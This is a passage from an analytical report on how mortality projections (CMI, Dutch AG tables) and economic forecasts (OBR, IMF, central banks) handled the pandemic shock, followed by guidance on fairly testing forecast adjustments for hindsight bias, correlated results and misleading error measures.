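The projection treats any mortality attributed to the overlay as temporary. A shorter half-life means that more of the mortality of 2021 to 2024 counts as underlying, which lowers projected life expectancy. The CMI slightly preferred a half-life of one year but also considered nine months reasonable. Barnett Waddingham estimates that the choice between them changes life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5 per cent. Choosing a half-life is still a matter of judgement, as choosing the weights was, but users can compare a half-life with the observed course of death rates, whereas few could explain what a weight of 15 per cent meant.

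Some firms had already used overlays on a trend estimated only from pre-2020 data. Barnett Waddingham objects that such a trend can never reflect economic, social or medical changes since 2019. In the CMI's version, new data can alter both the trend and the overlay. But if the chosen half-life is too short, the model will treat a slowly fading pandemic effect as a worse underlying trend.

CMI_2024 also replaced the single period term with five, because trends had diverged by age. Compared with the 2015–2019 average, mortality in 2024 was 6 per cent lower at ages 75 to 100 and 5 per cent higher at ages 20 to 44. A single term would have averaged these opposite changes. The CMI first proposed three terms and settled on five after consulting users.

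### The effect on life expectancy

The original proposal would have raised life expectancy at 65 by about five weeks for men and lowered it by about a week for women. The final version, which the CMI (2025) released in June, raised it by about three months for men and two weeks for women. The CMI attributes the increase at pensioner ages, particularly for men, to letting trends differ by age, so the three months are a poor measure of the overlay's effect.

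CMI_2025 kept the same method and added a year of data. The CMI (2026) reported in March that mortality in 2025 was the lowest on record and 2 per cent below 2024, so life expectancy rose again.

| Version | Treatment of the pandemic years | Change in cohort life expectancy at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| CMI_2020 | 2020 ignored | No material change intended |
| CMI_2021 | 2020 and 2021 ignored | No material change intended |
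| CMI_2022 | 2020 and 2021 ignored, 25% weight on 2022 | About six months lower |
| CMI_2023 | 2020 and 2021 ignored, 15% weight on 2022 and 2023 | Almost unchanged |
| CMI_2024 | Full weight on all years, overlay that halves yearly | Men about three months higher, women about two weeks |
| CMI_2025 | As in CMI_2024 | Men about eight weeks higher, women about six weeks |

If the fall in CMI_2022 was similar for both sexes, the two latest versions have reversed most of it for men but only about a third for women.

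Under its guidelines, the CMI will consider changing the method if a new year's mortality differs from the previous trend by more than 3.5 per cent, or if life expectancy moves by more than 0.5 per cent between versions, according to Barnett Waddingham. CMI_2025 raised life expectancy for 65-year-old men by 0.68 per cent (Daneel, Bale and colleagues, 2026, *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages*). The committee reviewed several parts of the method, including the shape of the overlay by age, and left them unchanged.

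The next update may well cross the threshold too. By mid-April 2026, mortality was running 2 per cent below the previous year. If that holds for the whole year, Daneel and colleagues expect an unchanged model to raise life expectancy at 65 by about 1.0 per cent for men and 0.8 per cent for women. Even with no improvement in 2026, they expect increases of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.

### RGA's test of three views

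Honeywell and Anderson of RGA compared three views of what happens to mortality after the pandemic in *Predicting Post-Pandemic Mortality* (September 2026). They represented each view by a different calibration of the CMI model and fitted it to people aged 65 to 95 in the UK, the United States and the Netherlands. Their UK and US conclusions depend on two of the views: a "return to pre-pandemic", in which death rates rejoin the path that actuaries expected before 2020, and a "change in direction", in which they follow a new course.

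| Country | Mortality compared with pre-pandemic expectations | Life expectancy under "change in direction" |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Returning to them, once the estimate for 2026 is included | About 1% lower than under "return" |
| United States | Men back since 2023, women slightly above in 2023–2025 | Very similar to "return" |
| Netherlands | Falling since 2020, but still well above | About 3% lower than pre-pandemic expectations |

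For the UK, Honeywell and Anderson consider a return the most likely outcome and suggest that actuaries may have abandoned that assumption too early. They find that the standard settings of CMI_2025 are closest to a change in direction. Both calibrations fit the data so far, but switching to a return would raise projected UK life expectancy by about 1 per cent, twice the change that would prompt the CMI to review its model.

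The UK result depends largely on low mortality in 2026, a year that had not finished when Honeywell and Anderson downloaded their data in August. The 2026 figures are therefore projections from part of the year and exclude the start of the next winter. The CMI had noted in June 2025 that mortality in 2024, though a record low, was still higher than its model had projected before the pandemic. The two findings are compatible because the CMI's comparison covers all ages, and death rates have recovered less among working-age adults than among pensioners.

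RGA also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells insurers cover against people living longer than expected, and higher life expectancy assumptions make that cover worth more. The CMI's own figures for 2025 and early 2026 also show very low mortality, so this interest is no reason to dismiss the analysis, but an insurer negotiating a price should check the calibration for itself.

Total mortality can return to its old path while some of the pandemic's effects persist, because lower mortality from one cause can offset a lasting increase from another. In the presentation by Daneel and colleagues, Andrew Hunt of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re attributes much of the fall in mortality above age 80 to fewer dementia deaths than expected. At ages 45 to 65, deaths from heart disease and liver cirrhosis remain high and are falling only gradually. A model of total deaths cannot separate these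 changes. Honeywell and Anderson acknowledge that they did not examine other causes of change.

Other forecasters expected a slower return. InsuranceNewsNet's *Post-COVID 19 'excess mortality' rates could remain high for another decade* reports a study by reinsurer Swiss Re in which pandemic-linked excess mortality in the UK and the United States disappears by 2028 in the optimistic scenario and lasts until 2033 in the pessimistic one. RGA dates the return to 2023 for American men aged 65 to 95, but this comparison is weak evidence about younger adults.

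### Using one country's settings in another

The calibration for a change in direction lowers Dutch life expectancy by about 3 per cent but has almost no effect in the United States. American mortality in 2024 and 2025 was so close to the old path that the same settings produced a return to that path instead of the intended change. An actuary who copied the settings would unknowingly make a different assumption in each country. Honeywell and Anderson recommend choosing a view first and then finding the settings that produce it in each population.

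The timing of the shock also differs. The standard overlay peaks in 2020 and halves every year, but excess mortality in the United States was about as high in 2021 as in 2020. IFoA's *CMI Model* (2025), an article from the actuaries' professional body, applies the standard overlay to data for American men from 1984 to 2023. The fit is poor, especially for 2021, and underlying mortality appears to rise that year before falling again. This is because the overlay has already halved by 2021, so the model assigns the rest of that year's excess to the trend.

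The CMI therefore added a flexible overlay, which lets users set the effect for each year and age. For American men, the article keeps the overlay at its 2020 level in 2021 and halves it every year after that. If the 2020 effect is 100, the effects for 2020 to 2023 are 100, 100, 50 and 25, instead of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. This schedule fits the data better and gives a more plausible underlying trend. Australia would need a different one, because its mortality did not jump materially until 2022.

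This flexibility helps separate a past shock from the trend, but the CMI chose the American schedule with hindsight. A schedule with a separate value for each year could also fit almost any course of mortality, including a lasting change that an actuary would prefer to treat as temporary.

The same problem arises within a country. Barnett Waddingham reports that mortality rose less in 2020 among members of UK defined benefit pension schemes than in the general population, and that the members' mortality in 2021 was similar to 2019. An overlay fitted to everyone in England and Wales would overstate the temporary effect for these members.

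Settings may also not transfer between countries with similar total excess mortality. Hunt found that the Netherlands and England and Wales had similar overall excess mortality but very different causes of death. Deaths from ill-defined and unknown causes had risen in the Netherlands but not in England and Wales, where deaths from alcohol-related liver disease had risen significantly. There is little reason to expect excess deaths from such different causes to fade at the same speed.

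### The Dutch actuaries' slower return

The Dutch actuaries' professional body publishes a new mortality projection every two years, and it used yearly halving before the CMI did. Its 2022 projection, AG2022, started from the excess mortality of 2020 and 2021 and assumed that it would halve every year from 2022. Koninklijk Actuarieel Genootschap's *Prognosetafel AG2024* (2024) compares that forecast with the outcome. The table gives period life expectancy in years for 2023.

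| Group | AG2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Men at birth | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| Women at birth | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Men aged 65 | 18.9 | 18.8 |
| Women aged 65 | 21.6 | 20.9 |

The forecast was nearly right for 65-year-old men and 0.7 years too high for 65-year-old women. AG2024 therefore assumed that the excess would decline more slowly, by 25 per cent a year from 2024, a half-life of 2.4 years. It also started from the excess in 2022 and 2023, because the early pandemic years did not show the effects of vaccination. About a quarter of the excess would remain in the fifth year of the projection, compared with 3 per cent under AG2022, and almost none after 17 years, around 2040.

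Even such a long delay had little effect on pensions. Cohort life expectancy fell by less than 0.1 years, and the reserves of a typical pension fund fell by 0.1 per cent for men and 0.2 per cent for women. For 85-year-olds, whose remaining years fall mainly in the period of high excess mortality, reserves fell by about 1 per cent.

The long-term effect is so small because the Dutch actuaries fixed the end point in advance. Their trend uses European data up to 2019, and both tables assume that mortality will return fully to that trend. The CMI includes recent data when it estimates its underlying trend, so persistent excess mortality gradually lowers its projected life expectancy. The Dutch method keeps a temporary shock out of the trend, but it also keeps out a lasting one until the actuaries change the assumption.

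AG2024's projection of life expectancy for Dutch men was too high from the start, but the yearly gain it forecast was about right. It projected 80.9 years at birth for 2024, while Statistics Netherlands' *Life table for Netherlands, 2024* gives 80.5. The projection had already been 0.4 years too high for 2023, partly because its excess term covers only people aged 55 and over. For 2025, Statistics Netherlands' *173 thousand deaths in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of about two months, close to the forecast increase for men of 0.2 years.

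The Dutch actuaries published their next table, AG2026, in September 2026. According to the announcement quoted in van Loef's *Structurele oversterfte NL verruimt pensioenbuffers* (2026), life expectancy is still rising, but more slowly than they had thought. Drimble's *Bijgestelde levensverwachting levert gepensioneerden meer uitkering op* (2026), a one-line summary of a newspaper article from the same week, adds that the actuaries now treat part of the excess mortality since 2020 as permanent. If so, in three successive tables they have assumed a half-life of one year, then one of 2.4 years, and then an incomplete return.

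The Dutch national statistics office has also lowered its forecast of remaining life expectancy for people who are 65 in 2032, from the 21.14 years it forecast a year earlier to 21.08 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Turning 65 in 2032?*). The difference is about three weeks, but the government uses this forecast to set the state pension age.

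## Economic forecasts after 2020: output, jobs and inflation

Economists asked whether output would return to its old path or whether part of the change would last, as actuaries did about death rates. They call a lasting loss of output "scarring" and usually measure it against the last forecast made before the shock. If output five years later is 3 per cent below that forecast, scarring is 3 per cent and the recovery ratio is 0.97. Scarring can occur because workers never return to the labour force, businesses close or firms cancel investment.

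Most official forecasters were too pessimistic about output in rich countries and far too pessimistic about jobs. They corrected this in 2021 but mostly kept assuming that inflation would soon return to target, which proved a much larger error.

### The UK's scarring assumption

In April 2020, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published an illustrative scenario in which output fell by 35 per cent in the second quarter and then recovered quickly, with no lasting loss. The OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report* (2020), published in July, set out three scenarios, two of which included lasting economic damage, or scarring.

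| | Upside | Central | Downside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output regains its old peak | Early 2021 | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Lasting loss against the March 2020 forecast | None | 3% | 6% |
| Output in 2024 (2019 = 100) | 107 | 104 | 100 |
| Peak unemployment rate | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Inflation in 2022 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

(The output figures for 2024 come from chaining together each scenario's yearly growth rates.)

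The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares these scenarios with what happened. Output was mostly between the central and upside scenarios, and by the end of the five years it was broadly in line with the central one. Unemployment peaked at a little over 5 per cent in late 2020, about half the peak in the most optimistic scenario. Although the scenarios covered a wide range of recoveries, all three had the government's wage subsidies ending in autumn 2020. The OBR assumed that 10 to 20 per cent of furloughed workers would then become unemployed, but the government extended the subsidies until September 2021.

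The OBR also reports growth of 18.1 per cent up to 2024–25, against 20.5 per cent in the central scenario. These figures must start from the low point of 2020–21, because output was far less than 18 per cent above its pre-pandemic level. The central scenario began with a deeper fall, so it needed more growth to reach the same level. This base effect makes the scenario look too optimistic.

In March 2021 the OBR still assumed scarring of 3 per cent. It cut this to 2 per cent in October, according to its *Overview of the October 2021 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2021), because vaccines had allowed the economy to reopen and people had adapted surprisingly well to restrictions. That same month, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *UK economic outlook* (2021) put output in 2024–25 at 2.5 per cent below the OBR's pre-pandemic forecast, counting the effects of both COVID-19 and Brexit.

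It is still unclear whether the OBR's assumption of a 3 per cent loss from the pandemic was too pessimistic, and the OBR says only that it may have been. If output ended up in line with the central scenario, it was about 3 per cent below the pre-pandemic forecast, as assumed. But the energy shock of 2022 and higher interest rates also lowered output, and unexpectedly high immigration raised it. The pandemic could have caused a smaller loss than assumed, and an unforeseen loss from energy prices could have made up the difference by chance.

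Forecasters also had poor data on how far output had recovered. *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID 19 pandemic* (2026), a review of the OECD's advice to its mostly rich member countries, found that real-time figures persistently understated GDP. By 2023, British statisticians put output at the end of 2021 at 1.2 per cent below its level two years earlier. They then revised this to 0.6 per cent above, a change almost as large as the OBR's 2 per cent scarring assumption.

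### Output and jobs in other countries

Forecasters agreed early on that growth would return. An and Loungani (2020), in *Growth in spring forecasts of recoveries*, compared IMF forecasts with averages of mainly private ones for 12 large economies. Both sets predicted growth in all 12 in 2021, and all 12 grew. A return to growth was easy to predict after such a deep fall, but the speed of recovery was much harder.

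In June 2020, the median policymaker at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected unemployment of 9.3 per cent at the end of the year, 6.5 per cent a year later and 5.5 per cent at the end of 2022. The actual rates were about 6.8, 4.2 and 3.6 per cent. In July, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expected 7.6 per cent at the end of 2021, which was 3.4 percentage points too high. The CBO has to assume that current laws stay in force, so it could not include the relief packages that Congress passed in December 2020 and March 2021. Part of its error therefore came from these policy changes, not from misjudging how quickly workers would find new jobs.

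In January 2021 the IMF expected US output in 2022 to be 1.3 per cent below its pre-pandemic estimate, The Daily Upside's *IMF Says U.S., China Will Lead Pandemic Comeback* reported. By April it expected 2022 output to be higher than it would have been without the pandemic, according to the Financial Times' *Pandemic will leave little lingering damage for advanced economies, says IMF*.

In April 2021, the IMF's *After-Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic* forecast that world output in 2024 would be about 3 per cent below pre-pandemic projections. The comparable loss after the financial crisis had been almost 10 per cent. The IMF based its forecast partly on recessions in 115 countries since 1957. Losses after six earlier epidemics had been smaller than those after financial crises, and rich countries, unlike poorer ones, had usually recovered fully from deep but short recessions.

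In the IMF's 2021 forecasts, expected output losses for 2022 were about 2.5 percentage points larger for a country whose tourism share was one standard deviation above average, other things equal. Expected losses were smaller in countries with larger relief packages. The IMF estimated these relationships from its own forecast revisions rather than from actual output, so they show only what its economists believed in 2021.

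Three years later, the IMF (2024) estimated that most countries had suffered less scarring than it had expected, and US output had already passed its pre-pandemic trend. Tooze, in *Soft slow and scarred*, puts the loss in other advanced economies at about 2 per cent and in low-income countries at three times as much. The IMF's chief economist, Gourinchas (2024), in *Global Economy Remains Resilient Despite Uneven Growth, Challenges Ahead*, reported more scarring in low-income countries. The IMF was therefore right in 2021 about which countries would lose most, but too pessimistic about many of the others.

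The IMF usually errs in the opposite direction. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17*, Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that the IMF's growth forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. Lowering the pandemic forecasts to correct for this would have made the US forecast worse, as the correction based on the financial crisis did.

### Why inflation was expected to fall back

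Forecasters had good reasons in 2020 to expect low inflation. It had often been below target in previous years, and the OBR thought the pandemic would reduce demand and supply together, leaving little pressure on prices. Its scenarios therefore differed in output but had the same inflation rates: 1.3 per cent in 2021, 1.9 per cent in 2022 and 2 per cent from 2023. The Financial Times reported that in April 2021 the IMF was still forecasting a rapid US recovery without inflationary pressure.

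Models estimated on calm decades supported this view. In the mean-reverting formula used earlier for a level shift, suppose inflation averages 2 per cent and 0.6 of any gap from that average remains after each quarter. If inflation reaches 6 per cent, the model forecasts 4.4 per cent for the next quarter and 2.5 per cent after a year. But if 0.9 of the gap remains after each quarter when inflation is high, inflation will still be 4.6 per cent after a year. The calm decades contained almost no evidence about how inflation behaves at 6 per cent, because inflation rarely rose that high.

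Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had this problem with its main model, MAJA. The economists Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins evaluated the bank's record for the Swedish parliament in January 2026. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, they criticised MAJA for assuming that inflation reverts to its mean, that firms change prices at a fixed frequency, and that prices always rise in proportion to a fall in the currency. Research they cite found that 17.4 per cent of a currency movement feeds into prices when inflation is high, but only 6.9 per cent when it is low.

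Central banks also have a reason, independent of past data, to forecast that inflation will return to target. They set interest rates to bring it there, so forecasting a miss several years ahead would mean predicting that their own policy would fail. The OBR likewise assumed that the Bank of England would bring inflation back to 2 per cent.

### The size of the inflation errors

The table shows forecasts from the end of 2021, when inflation was already well above target. The Federal Reserve and Bank of England figures are for the fourth quarter compared with a year earlier, and the European Central Bank (ECB) figures are yearly averages. All figures are percentages, and some are approximate.

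| Central bank | Forecast for 2022 | Outcome | Forecast for 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2021 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| ECB, December 2021 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Bank of England, November 2021 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

All six forecasts were too low. The Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5 per cent in April 2022, but it reached 11.1 per cent that October.

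A forecast of a total can be close to the outcome when large errors in its parts offset each other. The OBR's central scenario of July 2020 put government borrowing in 2024–25 at 4.6 per cent of GDP, and the outcome was 5.2 per cent. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, largely because prices had risen by 23.8 per cent since 2020–21 instead of 7.7 per cent. Debt interest alone was £106 billion, against £30 billion in the scenario. Debt as a share of GDP was still 8.8 percentage points lower than in the scenario, because inflation had also raised GDP in cash terms.

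### The dispute over the 2022 energy shock

Many forecasters attribute most of the inflation error to unforeseeable events, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Gas prices in 2022–23 were five times as high as the OBR had assumed in March 2021, based on market prices. The shock also held back output in the countries most exposed to it. According to the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2024), the euro area grew by 0.4 per cent in 2023, held back by its exposure to the war, while the United States grew by 2.5 per cent. Supply problems were raising inflation even before the invasion. In a 2023 paper, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated that energy and food prices and shortages of goods caused most of the early rise in US inflation, while the tight labour market became important only later.

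Critics point out that forecasters made large errors before Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2020 the Federal Reserve's median forecast for inflation at the end of 2021 was 1.8 per cent, but the outcome was almost 6 per cent. The economist Lawrence Summers warned in February 2021 that the planned US relief spending was far larger than the shortfall in demand. In the UK, inflation averaged 4.0 per cent in the financial year 2021–22, which had only five weeks left when the war began. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) calls this the largest overshoot of its inflation forecast since it began forecasting in 2010. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) attributes the overshoot to demand that recovered more strongly than expected and ran into supply constraints, which the war then made worse.

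An error's date does not always show which of the two kinds it is, because European gas prices were already rising in 2021. The OBR's March 2023 forecast, made when the OBR already knew about the war, is a cleaner test. It expected prices to rise by 4.8 per cent over the next two years, but they rose by 8.2 per cent. A new energy shock cannot explain this error, because gas prices in 2023–24 were about half what the OBR had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

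The OBR traces much of the error to "second-round effects", in which workers and firms respond to higher energy bills by raising wages and other prices. In March 2022 it assumed that these would add 25 per cent to the direct effect of energy prices. It later put the figure at closer to 50 per cent. If energy directly adds 4 points to inflation, the total effect is 5 points under the first assumption and 6 under the second. The OBR suggests that the response was stronger because inflation was already high and workers were scarce. Both conditions resulted partly from the recovery from the pandemic, so if the OBR is right, the extra point cannot be attributed to the war or the recovery alone.

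The evidence suggests that the recovery assumption accounts for more of the US forecast error in 2021, and the energy shock for more of the European error in 2022. Forecasters then failed to predict how slowly UK inflation would fall, largely because they misjudged how wages and prices would respond to a shock they already knew about.

Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025), in *On the detection of structural breaks*, argue that central banks could have anticipated the change. Standard tests miss very recent breaks, so their method takes a known major shock as its starting point and repeats the test with each new figure. Their simulations suggest that it would have detected a break in inflation by the end of 2020, whereas the Federal Reserve and ECB waited until 2022 to tighten policy. But detecting a break does not show where inflation is heading. Euro-area prices were slightly lower in December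 2020 than a year earlier, so a central bank that extrapolated from a break detected then might have prepared for falling prices.

### The Bernanke review and its aftermath

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become markedly less accurate, but that other central banks had done about as badly. He attributed much of the deterioration to unusually large shocks, but also found that the Bank relied on outdated software and a central model with serious shortcomings. Staff made up for these with many judgemental adjustments, which made it harder to learn from errors.

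The review made 12 recommendations, including overhauling the model, regularly examining past errors, and publishing scenarios that show what the Bank would do if its main assumptions were wrong. Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a central forecast surrounded by probability bands.

*Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* notes that the Bank began publishing a separate forecast evaluation report in January 2026. The newsletter also describes a wider move among central banks towards scenarios without a central projection. Scenarios can show that policymakers have considered an outcome, but without probabilities their coverage can't be checked, as in the first tourism competition. The coverage of the OBR's three scenarios of July 2020 can't be checked either, and none of them included high inflation.

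The OBR has raised its assumption about second-round effects and revised its equations for wages and for the prices of goods and services that are not traded internationally. Another sharp rise in energy prices tested these changes almost at once, in early 2026, just after the OBR had finished its March forecast.

### The Riksbank's account of its errors

The Riksbank's forecast errors were much smaller by 2025. Its *Account of Monetary Policy 2025* (March 2026) compares the bank's average forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

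| Per cent | Forecast in 2023 | Forecast in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Inflation without energy | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| GDP growth | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unemployment | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Policy interest rate | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The Riksbank had expected a stronger recovery and lower inflation. It attributes the inflation error mainly to an unusual effect of updating the weights in the price index, and to food prices. It judged that neither was likely to last, so it cut interest rates despite the overshoot. In December 2025 inflation was again close to 2 per cent, and the bank's *Account of Monetary Policy in 2025* (2026) concludes that this judgement was correct.

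*Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* instead interprets the same errors as a sign that the economy had changed while the models' parameters had not, because inflation was higher than forecast in every quarter and in forecasts from both years. It cites similar evidence from the ECB, whose forecast bias is concentrated in periods when inflation exceeds 1.8 per cent and disappears in tests that average over all periods. The argument is stronger for 2021 and 2022 than for 2025, because all the forecasts for 2025 concern the same four quarters and one unexpected change in the price index could make them all too low. The return to 2 per cent also fits a temporary disturbance better than a lasting change.

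### Judgement against simple models

To test whether its experts improve on its models, the Riksbank compared the forecasts it published between 2023 and 2025 with forecasts based on MAJA and on a VAR of 11 variables. Its published forecasts had smaller average errors for inflation up to six or seven quarters ahead, and for GDP at all but the longest horizons. However, they underestimated inflation slightly more than the models did. At longer horizons, the difference from the VAR was just under 0.2 percentage points. The bank concludes that judgement helped overall, but that giving the models more weight could have reduced the bias.

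The "model" forecasts in this comparison already contain earlier judgement, because the Riksbank uses each model to revise its previously published forecast. They also use the experts' estimate of current conditions. The comparison therefore does not test judgement against models alone, and a pure VAR might have done better or worse.

Simple rules have often matched experts in cleaner comparisons. Celasun and colleagues found that in up to half of countries, the average growth rate of recent years predicted growth two to five years ahead better than the IMF's forecast did. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, ran a similar test during the pandemic. In spring 2020, 86 teams used past data to forecast monthly changes over the next year in areas such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second round,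 which allowed teams to update their forecasts with new data.

The group reported in 2023 that the social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical mean or a no-change forecast. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. Most of these series probably changed less than output or travel did, and smaller changes favour a no-change forecast. The result therefore does not show that judgement is useless when borders close.

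Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong forecasting records, had much better results on questions about reopening, by its own account. Its *COVID-19* (2022) scores nine questions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. With two options, giving the right one a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02, and giving each 50 per cent scores 0.5.

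| Question | Brier score | Days on which the right answer was the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Return of American football or baseball | 0.007 | 100% |
| Reopening of New York City schools | 0.007 | 100% |
| Reopening of Disney's Magic Kingdom | 0.043 | 100% |
| London airport traffic | 0.083 | 74% |
| Tokyo Olympics | 0.086 | 95% |
| US airport screening numbers | 0.092 | 72% |
| Teaching in person at UCLA | 0.124 | 63% |
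| Los Angeles airport traffic | 0.151 | 57% |
| Fans at German Bundesliga matches | 0.298 | 49% |

(The company's text gives 0.109 for the Olympics.)

The average score across the nine questions is about 0.1, which is very good for questions that mostly opened in spring 2020. The forecasters gave practical reasons for their predictions, such as the money at stake for baseball teams and Florida's willingness to let Disney reopen. But the nine questions come from a set of more than 40 on COVID-19, and each score is an average over every day the question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly certain.

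The company compares its forecasters with statements in the media, not with a simple rule such as trusting the official date. That rule would have done very well on the Tokyo Olympics, which opened on schedule in July 2021 despite reports that Japan wanted to cancel. It would have failed on the Bundesliga, where some fans were back in the stadiums by 19 September 2020. The forecasters had favoured the right answer since early July, but moved away from it in August when Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return of fans.

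## How to test an adjustment made for a shock

Good Judgment's forecasters had to make their forecasts before anyone knew when stadiums would reopen. Most researchers who test a shock adjustment already know how the series recovered, so they can easily choose settings that fit that recovery without meaning to.

### What a fair test needs

The best protection against hindsight is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that registers forecasts of live data this way. Researchers who work with past data can leave the later figures out of a model, but knowing those figures can still influence their own choices. Boug and colleagues, for example, chose which quarters to correct after seeing consumption recover.

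A test on past data should also use the figures as statisticians first published them. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite research in which revisions to GDP growth averaged more than one percentage point at an annual rate. For each forecast, they used only the US data release available that month, and they measured errors against the release about six months after the target date. Epidemic counts also change as late reports arrive, so *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) uses the version of each series that was available on the forecast date.

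The researcher then needs to compare the forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as no change, and report how many methods they tried. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, simulated series that follow a random walk, for which no method can beat the no-change forecast except by luck. Picking the best of ten models on the test data produced a false success in 32 per cent of the simulated data sets. Choosing the model on earlier data and using the test data only once, for a formal comparison with the benchmark, cut this to between 0 and 1 per cent. A researcher who tries ten ways of handling the 2020 data and reports only the best runs the same risk.

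Finally, the researcher should run the same method with and without the adjustment. Li and Ruan's winning travel forecast beat the benchmarks, but only a comparison with the version without recovery ratios showed how much the ratios had contributed. Running both versions on calm years as well shows how much the adjustment reduces accuracy when there is no shock.

### Why twenty countries are not twenty trials

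If a method beats its benchmark in 20 countries that were all recovering from the same pandemic, it has passed far fewer than 20 independent tests. The earlier formula for cases with a shared cause applies here too. If *n* results have a correlation of *c*, their effective sample size, the number of independent results they are worth, is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

| Correlation | 20 cases count as | 7,631 cases count as |
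|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 7,631 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

When two methods are compared across countries, each country's result is the error of one method minus the error of the other. If these differences have a correlation of 0.5 between countries, no number of countries can provide more information than two independent ones. For example, if the whole world recovers faster than expected, the more optimistic method will be more accurate nearly everywhere, so the twentieth country where it does better adds very little information.

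The larger number in the table comes from Giannini (2026). *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights* estimates taxable income in Italian municipalities from satellite images, using models trained on 2012 to 2019 and tested on 2020 and 2021. A small neural network beat the no-change forecast with a test statistic above 4, where about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance. A statistic of 4 calculated as if 7,631 municipalities were independent would fall to about 0.5 if the differences between the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.01 across municipalities. Even with thousands of municipalities, the test covers only two unusual years.

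Forecasts for neighbouring dates also overlap. Two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of surprises, so a year of monthly forecasts gives little more than one independent result.

Testing a method on more countries helps show where it works within one shock, for instance whether it fails wherever borders stay closed, but evidence about the next shock has to come from other shocks. Simulated breaks, like those of Sprangers and colleagues, provide any number of independent trials, but only of the kinds of break the researcher thought to simulate.

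### The test window

In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga forecast New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead, using data from 1999 to 2024. The no-change forecast missed by an average of 1.44 percentage points over the whole period, but by 6.42 points in the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022. Those twelve quarters, out of about 100, account for just over half of the total error, so a ranking of forecasts over the whole period largely reflects how they did during the pandemic.

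Carriero and colleagues excluded all forecasts for January to June 2020 so that those months would not distort the comparison. That is reasonable for choosing a model for ordinary times, but it removes the months in which a shock adjustment matters most. Their test does include forecasts made during those months for later dates, so it still measures how well the models forecast the recovery.

Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting the results both ways. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) splits its sample at 1 March 2020 and finds nearly the same ranking of models before and after that date. This agreement is more convincing evidence for the ranking than a single average over the whole period.

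### The error measure

MASE divides a forecast's error by a scale, which is the error of a simple benchmark on the training data, normally from calmer times. In the New Zealand results, this scale seems to change with the test period. The no-change forecast's average error fell from 6.42 points in 2020–2022 to 0.85 in 2023–2024, but its MASE only fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Dividing each error by its MASE gives a scale of about 6.8 points in the first period and 1.0 in the second. One of the pretrained models had an average error 17 times as large during the pandemic as in 2017–2019, yet its MASE rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. These MASE figures can be used to rank methods within a period, but not to measure how much worse the forecasts became.

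Percentage errors become very large when the actual values are small. If 2,250 visitors arrive in a month and the forecast was 6,750, the error is 200 per cent, or 4,500 people. If 800,000 arrive and the forecast was 600,000, the error is 25 per cent, or 200,000 people. The symmetric version, SMAPE, divides by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, which limits it to 200 per cent. But when SMAPE is applied to growth rates, any forecast with the wrong sign scores 200 per cent. A forecast of −0.1 per cent for growth of 0.1 per cent scores as badly as a forecast of −10 per cent for growth of 10 per cent.

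Some measures hardly change from one forecast to another. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested models on daily rainfall, where about 73 per cent of days were dry. The models' central forecast was nearly always zero, so models of very different sizes had the same MASE on at least 97 per cent of the test windows. Data on arrivals at a closed border could cause the same problem.

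Averaging over countries also requires choosing weights. Which of Li and Ruan's curves was most accurate depended on whether destinations were weighted equally or by arrivals. An airline probably cares more about an average weighted by arrivals, while a researcher comparing national tourism policies probably cares more about an equally weighted one.

### When the better method changes over time

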